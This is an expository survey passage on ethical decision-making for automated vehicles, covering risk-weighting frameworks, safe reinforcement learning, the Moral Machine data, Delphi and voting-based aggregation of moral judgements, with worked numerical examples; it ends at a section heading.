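Ethical Valence Theory also uses estimates of harm, but it doesn't add them up across people. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed. The worse the likely injury, the stronger the claim. Each person also has a valence, which represents the priority society gives to people of that kind. Designers might base valences on vulnerability, for example, and rank pedestrians above people in cars. A "moral profile" specifies how the car settles conflicts between claims.

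Evans and colleagues describe two profiles. A risk-averse altruist protects the person with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the passenger is not severe. A threshold egoist protects the passenger, as long as the risk to someone with a higher valence is not severe. They set the threshold for "severe" at the change in speed that gives a certain chance of serious injury, typically 10%. This is about 25 km/h for a pedestrian. For someone in a car, it is 20 km/h for a driver's-side impact and 38 km/h for a rear impact.

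In the invented case, suppose the pedestrian has the highest valence, followed by the cyclist and then the passenger. The table shows the option selected under each profile for two definitions of "severe": an injury probability above 0.10 and one above 0.25. Ties go to the option that is safer for the person with the next-highest valence.

| Moral profile | Severe above 0.10 | Severe above 0.25 |
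| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-averse altruist | C: cycle lane | B: barrier |
| Threshold egoist | B: barrier | C: cycle lane |

With the lower threshold, the altruist is not allowed to expose the passenger to a risk of 0.20, so it endangers the cyclist. The egoist is not allowed to expose the pedestrian to a risk of 0.30 or the cyclist to a risk of 0.15, so it endangers its own passenger. Raising the threshold reverses both choices. Someone buying a car with an "altruist" setting could not predict whom it would protect without knowing the threshold.

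The theory applies only in emergencies. The car drives normally until every available action would endanger the lives of its passengers or other people, or break a traffic rule. The Munich planner has no separate emergency mode, so it doesn't depend on recognising an emergency correctly. Evans and colleagues concede that their car might choose the best response to one dilemma and end up in another.

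Choosing the criteria for valences is difficult even when the criteria look harmless. Evans and colleagues discuss an example from Noah Goodall in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the one with the helmet probably does less harm, but it gives motorcyclists a reason to stop wearing helmets. Hitting the one without a helmet looks like punishment for breaking the law. Evans and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to leave helmets out of the criteria, even though they affect how badly a rider is injured.

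### Lexicographic risk minimisation

A planner can also reduce road users' collision risks in a strict order of priority, as in an earlier framework that Li and Okhrin (2025) describe in *Learning to Drive Ethically*. This ranking is lexicographic, but it orders individual people's risks instead of principles.

The three people in the invented case can be put in six orders. The car always picks the option that endangers whoever comes last, whatever the order of the other two. It hits the barrier if the passenger is last, enters the cycle lane if the cyclist is last, and brakes in its lane if the pedestrian is last.

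This pattern depends on ties, such as the pedestrian's risk of 0.02 under both B and C. Real estimates almost never tie exactly, so a tiny difference in the first person's risk would usually determine the choice unless the designers treated small differences as ties.

### Learning to keep risk below a limit

Li and Okhrin trained a driving agent to keep risk low instead of having a planner compare trajectories by a formula. They used safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to maximise a reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. The reward covered speed, progress, comfort and arriving without a crash. The cost used the Munich terms for total risk, equal treatment and the worst-off, but not the one for responsibility.

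During training, the method adds a penalty of λ × (cost − limit) and increases λ while the cost exceeds the limit. The agent rarely met high-risk situations, so it had few examples to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore replayed past experiences more often when the agent had predicted their reward or cost badly. Without this replay, the agent failed to keep its cost below the limit in training. Similar difficulties might help explain why an agent trained with the same kind of penalty did so badly in the MoralityGym benchmark, although nobody has tested this.

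The researchers trained the agents on 1,300 scenarios recorded in US traffic and evaluated them on 75 others. The table gives average risks for an agent trained on the reward alone and for agents with a limit on their own risk ("selfish") or on everyone's ("ethical").

| Agent | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only | none | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
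| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

At the strictest limit, the selfish agent posed 75% less risk to others than the reward-only agent, and the ethical agent posed 82% less. Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all, because a car that avoids collisions to reduce its own risk also avoids hitting other people.

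Li and Okhrin conclude that ethical driving protects the car as well. That holds at the two stricter limits but not at 1.0, where the selfish agent had the lower risk. The results also varied a lot. At the strictest limit, the standard deviation of the risk to others was about 0.07 for both agents, more than twice the difference in risk between them.

In one ordinary driving scenario, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The reward-only agent tries to overtake and leaves the cyclist very little room, while the ethical agent stays behind. The agents had an easier task than a real car would, because they received accurate information about everyone nearby, and the cost calculation took the future paths of pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings, with some random noise added.

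### Risk from other people's perspective

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise planners that estimate risk only from the car's own point of view. Suppose a car passes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in front. Its planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it has the car's intended path, but the other driver has no warning and may reasonably feel in danger.

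The planner estimates the risk of each collision twice, once based on the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once based on that person's uncertainty about the car. An egoistic planner minimises the first estimate, an altruistic planner minimises the second, and a collective planner minimises their average. All three also try to follow the planned route at the planned speed.

The researchers simulated 683 scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recorded motorway traffic. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic planner and three times each with the collective and altruistic planners, assuming low, moderate and then high uncertainty among other road users about the car. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.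 The altruistic planner had the highest combined risk because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer.

Considering other people did not always slow the car down. In the merging scenarios, the collective car travelled 94.2 metres on average when others could predict it well, compared with 92.6 for the egoistic car. The collective car could take a narrow gap because its plan relied on other drivers expecting the move. At T-junctions, the egoistic car travelled slightly further.

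Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner does not account for differences in how badly a collision would hurt each road user and in how well road users can predict each other. The objection about prediction is fair, but the one about injuries seems wrong, because the Munich formula gives the pedestrian and the car different values of Δv.

The second kind of estimate is less clearly a measure of danger. Surprising another driver can cause a crash if the driver brakes or swerves in response. But the simulated road users did not react to the car, and the researchers set the three levels of uncertainty by hand. The percentages therefore show that the planner reduced the quantity it was minimising, but not that it would reduce injuries on a real road.

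### Errors in the estimates

All these methods depend on accurate risk estimates. In the invented case, B and C swap places in the ranking by total risk if the cyclist's true risk is 0.19 instead of 0.15. A car could easily make an error of that size about someone it detected a second earlier.

The Munich planner's collision probabilities account for uncertainty about where others will go, but not for errors in detecting and locating people or in controlling the car. The predictions can also be overconfident. Tolksdorf and colleagues used a prediction network called WaleNet, which appears to be the one in the Munich planner, and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements with too much confidence. When that happened, they switched to a simpler model that assumed constant speed and turning.

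Harm is no easier to estimate. The thresholds that Evans and colleagues use for people in cars are based on front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55 wearing seat belts. A car usually cannot tell how someone in another vehicle is sitting or how well that vehicle will withstand the impact.

Random errors matter because a planner that picks the lowest risk estimate from thousands of trajectories will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. Systematic errors are worse, because they affect the same people every time. If the model consistently underestimated the danger to cyclists, every car that used it would steer towards cyclists too often. Regulators could look for this by comparing predicted and actual injuries for each group, but they would need data from many accidents.

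### Choosing the weights

Equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues used only as an example, can give strange results. Suppose the car has another option, E, that puts all three people at a risk of 0.12. Its total risk is 0.36, almost twice C's 0.19. But the three risks are identical, so J_E is zero and J_B + J_E is 0.12, compared with 0.150 for C. The planner would therefore choose E, making the pedestrian and the passenger six times as likely to be injured in order to lower the cyclist's risk by 0.03.

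To avoid this, the weight on equal treatment has to be less than about 0.65 times the weight on total risk. Other numbers would give a different limit, so no single ratio rules out every such case. Tolksdorf and colleagues mention a published comment with a similar complaint, that some of the Munich planner's principles can directly oppose each other.

There is also no agreement on who should set the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus among all road users, but they also call user choice an important requirement. These aims conflict if owners can choose a weight that moves risk from themselves to cyclists. The range of permitted settings is a political question under the distinction that Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues draw, so it seems to be a matter for legislation. Surveys could inform that decision, but people would need to see how a weight affects particular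 cases, since few could judge a ratio of 0.65 in the abstract.

### Whether responsibility should count

Geisslinger and colleagues offer two reasons for giving less weight to risks to people who cause danger. It seems unfair for a careful cyclist to bear the risk created by someone else's recklessness. And if pedestrians know that cars will always stop, some may step out in front of them on purpose.

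To assign responsibility, the planner works out the area each person could reach while obeying traffic rules. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the person may be responsible for it. The planner also takes into account what each driver could have done, so it assigns responsibility to a car that hits another from behind. Future research will need to determine how much responsibility a given violation deserves.

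A car can detect a violation but rarely its cause. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one who is fleeing danger. A more ordinary example is a child who runs out between parked cars, like the one in Santa Monica. The child may well leave the legally reachable area, and the formula would then discount the risk to that child. Yet few people would hold a young child responsible, and the discount would not deter young children from running out.

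Even for adults, the penalty seems out of proportion, since a court that fines someone for crossing on red considers the circumstances and does not injure them. The fairness argument is stronger when the alternative is to move danger onto someone uninvolved, but the steering rule already covers that case without requiring the car to judge anyone's conduct. A designer who still wants a responsibility term could keep r low, apply it only to clear violations by adults in motor vehicles, and set it to zero whenever the car is unsure what happened. The Munich simulations and Li and Okhrin's training both left the term out, so they don't show how it would work in traffic.

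## Training a classifier on human moral judgements

A designer who cannot justify a particular set of risk weights or order of principles could try to estimate people's priorities from their judgements of example cases. Researchers collect these judgements, encode the options in each case as features and train a classifier, which the system then applies to new cases.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this for cars, using 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons from about 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. They intend the result only as a last resort, when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. A classifier used this way would replace the ranking step of a staged pipeline and leave the permissibility filter in place.

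### The Moral Machine

The website went online in June 2016. Each dilemma shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, a group of one to five characters dies, and if it swerves, another group dies instead. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. The 20 kinds of character include children, pregnant women, doctors, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

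Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session has 13 dilemmas, one completely random and two about each of six factors: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The software also varies three other factors: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

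The effect of a factor is the difference it makes to a character's chance of survival, averaged over all other factors. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young, so visitors saved the younger group roughly three times out of four. The strongest preferences were for saving the young over the old, humans over animals, and more lives over fewer. Visitors had only weak preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. They also tended to save women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

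Of the visitors, 492,921 answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference or changed one by as much as 0.1.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
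- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preferences for saving the young and people of high status were comparatively weak.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. It had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for saving women, the young, the fit and people of high status.

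The researchers standardised each preference across countries before grouping the countries, so the clusters show where a preference is relatively strong or weak, not where it reverses. Some differences correlate with social conditions. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with greater economic inequality, people distinguished more between characters of high and low status.

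In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) found something similar with three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The 70,000 responses had the same general pattern in every country, but its strength varied considerably.

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries' populations. "The Moral Machine experiment" (2018) warns policymakers against treating the data as the final word on what society wants. The dilemmas also leave out the uncertainty in real driving about who the people are and who will die.

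### From answers to weights

Noothigattu and colleagues describe each option by 23 features. These record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 kinds of character, and how many there are in total. If x is an option's list of features and β is a list of weights, the option's average utility is the weighted sum

β·x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃.

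The model assumes that a person's utility for an option varies randomly around this average, following a normal distribution with a variance of ½. Someone comparing options X and Z picks whichever has the higher utility at that moment. The difference between the two utilities then has a variance of 1, so

P(X preferred to Z) = Φ(β·x − β·z),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If the average utilities are equal, the probability is 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.84, and a difference of 2 gives 0.98.

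Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. If a person made n comparisons, choosing xⱼ over zⱼ in comparison j, the log-likelihood is

L(β) = Σ log Φ(β·xⱼ − β·zⱼ), summed over j = 1 to n.

Because this function is concave, it has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, so a computer can maximise it efficiently.

The average visitor made about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights, so some set of weights will usually fit all of that visitor's answers perfectly. Scaling those weights up raises the likelihood, so one visitor's answers cannot determine a single best set.

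Tests on simulated voters with known weights show roughly how many comparisons the method needs. With ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the learned weights led to the same group choice among five options as the true weights 84.3% of the time. With 100 comparisons per voter, this rose to 92.4%.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out when they merge different people's weights. They also cite later work by Kim and colleagues, which assumes that individuals' weights come from a common distribution, so everyone's answers help estimate each person's weights. In a related project for the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue, many participants answered up to 100 questions about who should receive donated food. The resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

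### The driving case with learned weights

Suppose a model fitted to people's judgements of risky manoeuvres weights the pedestrian's risk at −5, the passenger's at −4 and the cyclist's at −8. The weights and the case are both invented. Multiplying each risk by its weight gives the following utilities.

| Option | Pedestrian (−5) | Passenger (−4) | Cyclist (−8) | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
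| A: brake in lane | −1.50 | −0.08 | 0 | −1.58 |
| B: swerve into the barrier | −0.10 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.90 |
| C: swerve into the cycle lane | −0.10 | −0.08 | −1.20 | −1.38 |

The car chooses B. The model predicts that a person would prefer B to C with probability Φ(0.48), or 0.68, and B to A with probability Φ(0.68), or 0.75. If the model's weight for the cyclist were closer to zero than −4.8, the car would choose C, as it did under the Munich formulas.

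Suppose one person preferred B to C, B to A and C to A. The likelihood of those answers under these weights is 0.68 × 0.75 × 0.58, or about 0.30. If the person had preferred C to B instead, the likelihood would be 0.14, and the fitting procedure would adjust the weights to make C more attractive.

Doubling all three weights would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the probability of preferring B to C from 0.68 to 0.83. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently people answer as well as what they care about.

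The Moral Machine data could not supply these weights, because its scenarios include no cyclists and present every death as certain. Multiplying a weight by a probability also assumes that people find a 0.30 risk ten times as bad as a 0.03 risk, which a survey without uncertain outcomes cannot establish.

### What a neural network found

A weighted sum treats each feature separately, so it cannot represent a person who cares about jaywalking in some dilemmas and ignores it in others. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, used a neural network to look for such patterns. They trained each model on 80% of 12,478,340 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and tested it on the other 20%.

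| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Every character has the same weight | 57.1% |
| One weight for humans, another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each kind of character | 73.2% |
| The same, plus penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The simple models closely resemble the pairwise model but use a logistic curve instead of a normal one. The network received the same information as the best simple model but could combine the features in any way. Agrawal and colleagues then looked for dilemmas where the network did much better. The table gives the percentage of people who saved the first character, and the two models' predictions.

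| Dilemma | People | Best simple model | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pregnant woman crossing illegally, or cat crossing legally | 77.9 | 41.1 | 79.7 |
| Old woman crossing illegally, or cat crossing legally | 67.0 | 30.6 | 62.2 |
| Old man crossing legally, or boy crossing illegally | 35.0 | 64.7 | 34.1 |
| Man, or boy | 11.3 | 41.7 | 9.7 |

In the first dilemma, the simple model predicts that most people would save the cat. The woman is crossing illegally and the car has to swerve to save her, and these two penalties together outweigh the difference between a human and a cat. Most people evidently care much less about jaywalking when the choice is between killing a person and killing an animal. This resembles a lexicographic ranking with species at the top, although people did not reliably favour the humans when all of them were criminals.

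Agrawal and colleagues added six features that mark the type of dilemma, such as humans against animals or old against young. The simple model's weights were still readable, and its accuracy rose to 77.1%, almost the same as the network's.

The Moral Machine's designers used these six types to generate the dilemmas. They did not tell visitors about the types, so people may really think in these categories. But real emergencies rarely come sorted by type, and features that improve predictions on this website might not help on a road.

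An accuracy of 77% may also be close to the maximum for a model that knows nothing about the individual visitor. When 77.9% of people save the pregnant woman in a dilemma, such a model can predict at most 77.9% of their choices correctly.

### Delphi and judgements on free text

Delphi is a language model that takes a description of an action in ordinary English and returns a short moral judgement. It can give a free-form answer, answer yes or no, or compare two actions. The Allen Institute for AI trained it specifically for this task and released it in October 2021 with a public web demonstration and a paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*

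Delphi's developers assembled its 1.7 million training judgements, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from existing collections of social norms, ethical scenarios, short moral stories and judgements about social bias. Each example pairs a situation with a judgement, and training presumably adjusts Delphi to make the recorded judgements more probable, as in the pairwise model. Delphi takes the text itself as input, so nobody has to choose a list of features.

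*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) traces much of the source text to Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In the collections that describe their annotators, the annotators were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. Delphi's developers acknowledge that the judgements mainly reflect English-speaking American culture.

Three crowdworkers rated whether each of Delphi's judgements was plausible, and the majority decided whether it counted as correct. Delphi's accuracy is therefore its rate of agreement with crowdworkers. If most of the raters share a prejudice, an answer that reflects it counts as correct.

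Some of Delphi's errors come from mixing different kinds of judgement. It said it was bad for someone with a soy allergy to drink soy milk, which is medical advice, and that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Other answers were inconsistent. According to the magazine Nautilus, Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable".

Free text can also be ambiguous. Talat and colleagues point out that "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" could mean either that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim has it. For a car, the wording would be a serious problem. "Swerving to save a pedestrian" and "swerving towards a cyclist" both describe option C, so whoever turned the sensor data into a sentence could change the verdict by choosing one description over the other.

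*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version, "Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment", in 2025. In it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues note that millions of people already use AI systems such as chatbots to help make decisions. Jiang and colleagues offer the training data and the model to other researchers on request.

### The same question on a different day

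The Moral Machine draws its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so visitors almost never see the same one twice. The data therefore cannot show whether people would give the same answer if they saw a dilemma again.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about kidney transplants. For each pair of fictional patients, participants chose which one should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, in a changing order and layout. The researchers analysed responses from 19 participants in their first study and 52 in their second.

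In the second study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Five of the 52 participants never changed an answer. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of changed answers on controversial pairs at about 10% to 18%.

Participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain those answers. On one pair of patients, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 seconds for the others. The researchers also estimated each participant's weights and used them to score the patients. Participants changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close.

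The pairwise model predicts occasional reversals because it assumes that utilities vary from moment to moment and that a small difference between two options produces inconsistent choices. These reversals are compatible with the model as long as researchers collect enough answers from each person.

Day-to-day changes in the weights themselves would be more damaging. To look for them, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and measured how often two models made the same prediction. For comparison, they simulated participants whose rules never changed. The table gives the average agreement between linear models in the second study.

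| Models compared | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Same simulated participant, different sessions | 89.3% |
| Same real participant, different sessions | 82.7% |
| Different real participants, all their sessions combined | 77.7% |

The simulated participants never changed their minds, so the 10.7% disagreement between their models comes from fitting each model to about 60 answers. Real participants' models disagreed 17.3% of the time. Estimation error probably accounts for more than half of that, though the simulation covers only one way of choosing. The rest is still a concern, because one person's models from different days were only five percentage points more alike than different people's models.

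Reflection can change answers too. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which some participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their choices. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether a patient's dependents should count. Others wanted more information and said it might change their answer.

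Averaging repeated answers can reduce random variation, but it is a mistake when someone has changed their mind. If a person has decided on reflection that dependents should not count, averaging their old and new answers gives dependents a weight the person never endorsed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a larger study of this problem, with 1,410 participants and up to five sessions. The same six pairs appeared twice in each session. Differences within a session are more likely to be noise, while a lasting shift between sessions suggests that the person's view has changed.

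### From common opinion to right action

Even perfectly stable answers would show only what people think. Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, the study of people's actual moral views. Talat and colleagues reply that a model that produces judgements about new situations is normative, because a moral judgement is a claim about how someone ought to act.

The difference affects how researchers should treat disagreement. A survey can report that 60% of people hold one view and 40% another, but a model that has to give a single verdict must discard one of them. Talat and colleagues also argue that an average of opinions cannot replace ethics, which develops through debate and dissent from accepted norms. A classifier trained on today's judgements would keep reproducing them even after people's views had changed.

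Noothigattu and colleagues note that philosophers have not agreed on principles that a programmer could simply adopt. They think a system can instead use an approximation that society agrees on. More modestly, Awad and colleagues expect people to reject cars whose ethical rules they find unacceptable, but do not think public preferences should necessarily be the main basis for policy.

Both are good reasons to consult the public, but neither shows that the majority is right. The Moral Machine's visitors tended to save executives over homeless people, and few designers would want to program a car to do that. Designers could remove social status from the features, and German law would require them to remove age as well, but they would then be correcting the data by a moral standard that came from elsewhere. If cars are not programmed to give children priority, Awad and colleagues expect a strong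 political backlash the first time one sacrifices a child.

### Dilemmas as benchmarks

Some researchers have used benchmarks (sets of test cases with a way of scoring the answers) to test whether systems behave ethically, comparing the systems' choices with human answers to dilemmas. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, calls this a category mistake because dilemmas are designed to have no right answer.

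According to LaCroix, philosophers use dilemmas to find out what drives their intuitions. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing someone in front of it. The death toll is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Foot proposed that negative duties, such as the duty not to kill, usually outweigh positive duties, such as the duty to rescue. The exercise suggests what may explain these intuitions if you have them, but it does not establish that diverting the trolley is right.

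Someone who denies that there are objective moral facts could answer that agreement with people is the closest thing to a measure of ethical behaviour. LaCroix accepts this but thinks it doesn't address his complaint that researchers often present a measurement of public opinion as a measurement of morality. He worries that companies could then advertise a car as ethical because it scored well on trolley problems.

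Describing the results accurately would meet much of this objection, because reporting that a model predicts 77% of visitors' choices requires no theory of ethics. The objection is also weaker for cases where people overwhelmingly agree. More than 99% of the answers to Boerstler and colleagues' uncontroversial kidney questions favoured the same patient, and a program that chose the other one would probably have a fault. Such cases can reveal gross errors, much like the scenarios with known answers that Dennis and Fisher recommend for testing an ethical policy, but they cannot show which of two competent systems handles hard cases better.

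### Verdicts without reasons

A linear model's choice can be explained arithmetically. In the driving case, C loses to B mainly because the cyclist's risk contributes −1.20 to C, while the passenger's risk contributes only −0.80 to B. But the weight of −8 doesn't explain why people wanted to protect the cyclist. They might have thought cyclists are fragile, or that this one had no part in the emergency.

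These reasons lead to different decisions in new cases. If the cyclist had caused the emergency by riding through a red light, people who wanted to protect an uninvolved person would object less strongly to C, while those who cared about fragility would object as strongly as before. The model would apply the same weight in both situations unless its builders had included responsibility as a feature and collected judgements about it.

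Researchers can try to infer the principles behind people's answers. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* analyses 51,122 Moral Machine users who answered all 13 dilemmas. It builds a moral profile for each user by counting how often their choices followed or disregarded the principles of several ethical theories. A profile can show that someone's choices fit a theory, but not why they made those choices. A person who always saves the larger group might be a utilitarian or might find that rule the easiest to apply.

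Agrawal and colleagues' result suggests that designers can get accurate predictions and keep readable weights, at least with data as tidy as the Moral Machine's. Delphi is harder to inspect because it has no short list of meaningful weights. Talat and colleagues add that Delphi is not an agent that can be held responsible, so a person or an organisation would have to answer for its mistakes. If a kidney went to someone else, the patient who missed out could reasonably ask whoever was responsible for a reason, and it would be a poor answer to say that most people in the training data would have chosen the same.

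## Combining many people's judgements into one decision

Different people's answers produce different weights, but a car can carry out only one manoeuvre. Aggregation turns the differing judgements into one decision, usually with a rule from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Aggregation would not correct moral mistakes that most people share, but Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it would cancel out mistakes peculiar to individuals, so the result might be better than any single person's judgement.

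### The four steps

Noothigattu and colleagues built their voting system for cars in four steps:

1. **Data collection.** Voters compare pairs of options. The Moral Machine supplied 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters.
2. **Learning.** A program fits the pairwise model to each voter's answers, which gives every voter a separate list of 23 weights.
3. **Summarisation.** The program merges the 1.3 million lists into one.
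4. **Aggregation.** When the car faces a dilemma, it uses the merged weights to choose among the options it has at that moment.

The first three steps happen in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models.

The program merges the lists by averaging each weight across all voters. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a summary model that would reproduce the voters' own mixture of rankings for any set of options, but they found no straightforward way to compute one. They matched utilities instead, and proved that the averaged weights come closest to the voters' mean utility for every option. Matching the mean utility can produce a different winner than matching the rankings would.

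### Why the voting rule stops mattering

Voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Plurality picks the option with the most first places. With m options, the Borda count gives an option m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on down to zero. Copeland's rule picks the option that beats the most others head to head.

The summary model lets the designer avoid choosing among these rules. It assigns a probability to every possible ranking of the options, and the designer can treat those probabilities as shares of an electorate. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest average utility then wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option do worse because voters ranked it higher. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all meet these conditions.

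The proof compares two options, a and b, where a has the higher average utility. Utilities vary by the same amount around their averages, so any ranking with a above b is at least as likely as the same ranking with a and b swapped. Suppose a rule chose b and rejected a. Moving b up and a down on the surplus ballots that favour a, until the two have changed places, can only help b and hurt a, so a must still lose. But this produces the original election with the names a and b exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike must now choose a. This contradiction means no such rule can choose b without also choosing a.

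This saves a lot of computing. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, but the car only has to calculate ten weighted sums and pick the largest.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove a stability result for Borda and Copeland. If some options become unavailable and at least one winner remains, the remaining winners still win and no other option becomes a winner. Ordinary elections can lack this property. Suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Borda chooses x, with 6 points per pair of voters against 5 for y. If u and v become unavailable, y wins by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. A car with such a rule could change its choice between two manoeuvres because a third, which it would not have chosen anyway, had become impossible. The summary model prevents this because an option's utility does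 not depend on what else is available.

Both results concern the electorate that the summary model describes. They don't establish that this electorate resembles the people who answered the questions.

### Two groups of voters

The invented driving case illustrates the difference. Suppose 60% of voters have the weights used earlier for this case, and the other 40% care much more about the passenger. The table lists the weights in the order passenger, pedestrian, cyclist.

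| Voters | Weights | A: brake | B: barrier | C: cycle lane | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority (60%) | −4, −5, −8 | −1.58 | −0.90 | −1.38 | B, C, A |
| Minority (40%) | −10, −3, −6 | −1.10 | −2.06 | −1.16 | A, C, B |
| Averaged model | −6.4, −4.2, −7.2 | −1.39 | −1.36 | −1.29 | C, B, A |

The averaged model chooses C, which neither group ranks first. If each group votes according to its own ranking, B wins under plurality by 60 votes to 40. B also wins under Borda, with 120 points per 100 voters against 100 for C and 80 for A.

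C is still a defensible choice, because it is everyone's second choice, while B is the minority's last. Antiplurality, a rule that picks the option with the fewest last places, would also choose C. So the theorem ensures that voting rules agree only within the summary model, and a designer who averages the weights has already made a choice on which those rules would have disagreed.

The result also depends on how much each voter's utilities vary from moment to moment. With the variation the pairwise model assumes, a randomly chosen voter would prefer C to B about 51.6% of the time and C to A about 53.8% of the time, and Borda would choose C. If every weight in the table were ten times as large, the variation would hardly affect anyone's choices, and Borda would choose B. The averaged model would choose C in both cases.

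Averaging also gives more influence to voters with large weights. If the majority's weights all doubled, its ranking would stay the same, but the averaged model would switch to B. In the pairwise model, people who answer more consistently get larger weights and therefore more influence. A designer could scale every voter's weights to the same overall size, but this would discard any real difference in how strongly people feel.

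### When voting rules agree

In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extend the theorem by studying two definitions of when a population as a whole judges one option better than another. Under pairwise majority dominance, a beats b if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a. Under position dominance, a beats b if at least as many voters rank a first as rank b first, at least as many rank a in their top two as rank b there, and so on down the ballot.

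The two can conflict, as in this profile of 11 voters, which Fioravanti and colleagues take from earlier work:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, a, c |
| 3 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, a, b |

Six of the 11 voters prefer a to b, so a wins by pairwise majority. But b wins by position dominance, because it has five first places against four for a, and nine voters put it in their top two against eight for a. Pairwise majorities can also form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. Position dominance may fail to rank two options. In the driving case, B has more first places than C, but C appears in everyone's top two, so neither dominates the other.

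When ballots are unrestricted, these problems affect many established rules. Fioravanti and colleagues show that seven of them, including Kemeny's and Dodgson's, can select b and leave out a even when a beats b by pairwise majority. The problems disappear if the ballots come from a random-utility model in which the options' utilities vary independently and follow one of several standard distributions, such as the normal, Poisson or gamma. Majority preferences then never form a cycle, the two kinds of dominance give the same order, and all seven rules select the same options, as do Borda and every other points system that gives strictly more points for each higher place. The rules are also stable, which extends the earlier result beyond Borda and Copeland.

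Fioravanti and colleagues think this helps designers justify a system's choice, since they can appeal to the merits of every rule that would have selected it. But the rules agree only after the designer has described a divided population with one model of this kind, which weakens the justification. The 11 voters in the table and the two groups in the driving case disagree in ways that no such model would produce.

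### What the accuracy figures measure

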